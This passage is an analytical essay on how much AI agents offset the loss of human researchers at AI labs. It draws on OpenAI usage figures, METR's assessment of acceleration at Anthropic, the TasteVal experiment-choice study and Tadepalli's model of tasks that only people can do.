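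Agents may not yet be very important to AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* found no public figures on what labs spend running agents for research. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, but that share could have started near zero.

### Agents at OpenAI and Anthropic

In November 2026 OpenAI published figures on how often its agents complete research tasks without human intervention. In October they completed an estimated 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so some of the improvement may come from better delegation.

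AI agents' success varies widely by type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks for running finished models. A lab that lost the engineers who write that code would have trouble replacing them with agents, though it could more easily use agents to replace some of the people who watch training runs.

OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth a day at list prices, about four times the mid-August figure, and the heaviest users reached $23,000. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day. That time includes failed attempts, so it doesn't mean each researcher had the equivalent of almost six good colleagues.

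Agents also supply some of the practical knowledge that a lab loses when experienced staff leave. OpenAI reported in September that agents were very good at fixing problems with its research systems. Several of its teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. A new hire at OpenAI can presumably get much of the same help from an agent.

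OpenAI also surveyed 101 people, and the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If the loss of staff also lasted three months, this suggests that six people with agents get about as much done as ten without. With a weight of 0.7 on compute and an elasticity of 1, losing all its agents would then slow a lab's research by 14%, more than twice the effect of losing ten researchers who account for a fifth of its effective research labour.

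The effect may be larger at Anthropic. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. If that is right, Anthropic's progress would be nearly 40% slower without that assistance. With the same weight and elasticity, a lab would have to lose about four-fifths of its effective research labour to slow down that much.

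These numbers are uncertain. METR didn't run a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. Much of the evidence comes from well-defined tasks, which are probably where agents help most.

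METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, while Tadepalli has attributed much of it to growth in R&D compute. Both could be right, because R&D compute is also used to run experiments and agents. Either way, a serious compute shortage would have slowed Anthropic down, though an ordinary one would still leave some agents running.

### Can agents choose experiments?

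Agents with good research judgement would do more to reduce the harm from losing senior researchers. According to The Rundown AI, people OpenAI interviewed still criticised the agents' judgement, and in August high-level planning made up only a tiny part of what agents wrote. But agents may be better at choosing experiments than this suggests.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this skill separately from coding. They gave a model a research problem, such as choosing data for pre-training, and asked it to describe an experiment in words. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran the experiment on one Nvidia H100 chip and reported the results. The first model then designed the next experiment. This cycle repeated until the experiments had used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours had passed.

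For comparison, 24 human experts did the same job with the same coding agent, but without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. They had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each of the eight tasks, and Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best human attempt on each.

The study measured how much chip time the experts and the models each needed to reach the same result. If the best expert needs 20 hours of chip time and a model needs 10, the model is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), while GPT-4, from 2023, was 0.03 times as efficient. Since December 2025, the best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months.

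An average attempt by Opus 5.5 also cost only $282, including the coding agent and the chip, compared with $9,123 for a human expert paid $119 an hour. A lab that loses a researcher skilled at this kind of work may therefore be able to replace that skill almost immediately.

Better judgement can take more compute. Jaffe and Sherburn tried a version of Claude Opus 5.0 that had to keep thinking between experiments until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It was 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary version, though the margin of error includes no improvement, and it cost 53% more. If the gain is real, a lab short of chips may have to run fewer experiments and also choose them less well.

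The eight tasks leave out much of what research leaders do, such as deciding which problems matter and what counts as progress, because each came with a fixed problem and a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half, from 1.12 to 0.54 times the experts'. The experts had not attempted this harder version, so they might have done worse on it too. One H100 is also far too little compute to show whether a method will work in a frontier training run, where experience of large runs should help most. Opus 5.5 refused one task, so its result covers only seven.

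None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented component, and the experts didn't invent anything either. Most of the experts' submissions and most of the better model submissions combined existing methods. The test therefore can't show whether people or models are more likely to invent something as important as the Transformer.

A more serious limitation is that, although models are quickly getting better at reaching a given result with little compute, the quality of their final results has improved much more slowly. Measured against the experts' results, that quality has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

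There is less evidence on choosing research projects, and it is mixed. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% agreement among human researchers. But the correct answers were the researchers' own preferences, so a model with better judgement than theirs could also score badly. In a separate Anthropic comparison cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

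### Tasks that still need people

Even if agents become very good, people may still have to do some tasks, and those tasks can then slow the rest of the research. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to models in which enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Such models imply that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than the GPT pioneer Alec Radford. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and the same objection applies to assuming that enough copies of a weak agent can replace a strong researcher.

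Tadepalli's own model divides research into many tasks that are complements. Agents can do a share α (alpha) of them, and only people can do the rest. Even with unlimited agents, research labour can't exceed this ceiling:

ceiling = L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Tadepalli sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks, a measure of how easily work on one task can replace work on another, at 0.61. At that value, agents that can do half of the tasks can raise research labour at most about sixfold, and agents that can do 80% can raise it at most about 62-fold. Once a lab reaches the maximum, losing 10% of its people reduces its research labour by 10%, no matter how many chips it has.

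Real labs have a limited number of agents, so they are below the ceiling. The table uses Tadepalli's formula to show how much research labour a lab would lose if 10% of its human researchers left. AI labour is measured by the number of human researchers needed to do the same work.

| Share of tasks agents can do | AI labour 6 times human labour | AI labour 60 times human labour |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8% | 9% |
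| 80% | 3% | 6% |
| 90% | 1% | 3% |

In this model, researchers matter more as a lab adds agents and less as agents learn to do more of the tasks. The loss from departures never exceeds 10%, which is what a lab without agents would lose. Human-only tasks can therefore keep researchers as important as they were before the lab had agents, but can't make them more important as a group.

Particular people could still become more important. Tadepalli's model assumes that any researcher can do any of the remaining tasks. Suppose instead that only 50 of a lab's 1,000 researchers can set its direction, and agents can do everything else. If ten of the 50 leave, the lab loses 20% of the labour that limits its progress, but only 1% of its headcount.

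The model also leaves out experimental compute, so the table shows losses of research labour rather than research output. If experimental compute has a weight of 0.7 and the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is 1, an 8% loss of research labour would reduce output by about 2.5%.

Tadepalli also used past AI progress to estimate which limit is easing faster. In the central estimate, each doubling of cumulative research effort raises the ceiling set by human-only tasks by 3.45 doublings, but raises the AI labour that a fixed number of chips can supply by only 1.07 doublings. The supply of AI labour was the tighter limit in 80% of simulations. This suggests that, over time, departures will matter less and the compute for running agents will matter more.

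But the estimate depends on how long people take to do the software and research tasks that AI can complete, which may be a poor measure of judgement. A research leader can decide in a ten-minute meeting to drop a project, and that decision may be harder for an agent than a week of coding.

Agents don't yet seem good enough to keep speeding up AI research without more people or chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that this would require each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's models gained 16 points after early 2025, and its staff then reported a fourfold speed-up from using Claude. That is about 9% per point, and the fourfold figure is probably too high. Labs therefore still have reason to worry about shortages of both researchers and chips, though the productivity gain per point appears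 to be rising.

### Will departures matter less or more?

One prediction is that departures will matter less, because agents are taking over the skills that people now take with them. An agent that has learned how a lab's systems work stays at the lab when a researcher leaves, and the researcher's successor can use it from the first day. Another is that departures will matter more, because the remaining people direct far more work. A research leader who backs the wrong idea can now waste thousands of agent-days as well as a human team's time.

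OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the important bottlenecks, which supports the second prediction. It also thinks compute may become a tighter limit as other bottlenecks ease. Choosing research directions could still be one of the hardest tasks to automate, but AI has already begun to contribute ideas. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's interviewees credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key pre-training insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that their advantage in ideas would last.

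The first prediction looks somewhat more likely for most researchers, including many senior ones. It is less certain for the few who choose a lab's main research programmes, because neither TasteVal nor the length of tasks AI can complete is a good measure of skill at making those choices.

A lab could test whether agents make senior researchers more or less important by giving extra agents to randomly chosen teams and comparing the results of teams with and without a senior researcher. If the extra agents mainly helped teams with a senior researcher, agents and senior researchers would be complements, and each departure would slow research more as labs added agents. If the other teams gained just as much, or caught up, departures would matter less. Because the best people often get the most promising projects, the lab would also need to assign senior researchers at random, or at least compare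 the same teams before and after a senior researcher left.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes a similar experiment with labour and experimental compute, but warns that it would be expensive. Using agents in place of human labour would cost less. An even cheaper option would be for labs to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both, though managers may not know.

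Agents also let well-funded researchers leave a frontier lab for a start-up without giving up most of the lab's research labour. If a start-up's 50 researchers used agents as much as OpenAI's median researcher, the agents would cost $120,000 a day at list prices, or $30 million over 250 working days. A famous founder with $1 billion can afford that. The start-up would still have to use models that the labs had chosen to release, and it couldn't afford many frontier-sized training runs to test what its agents found.
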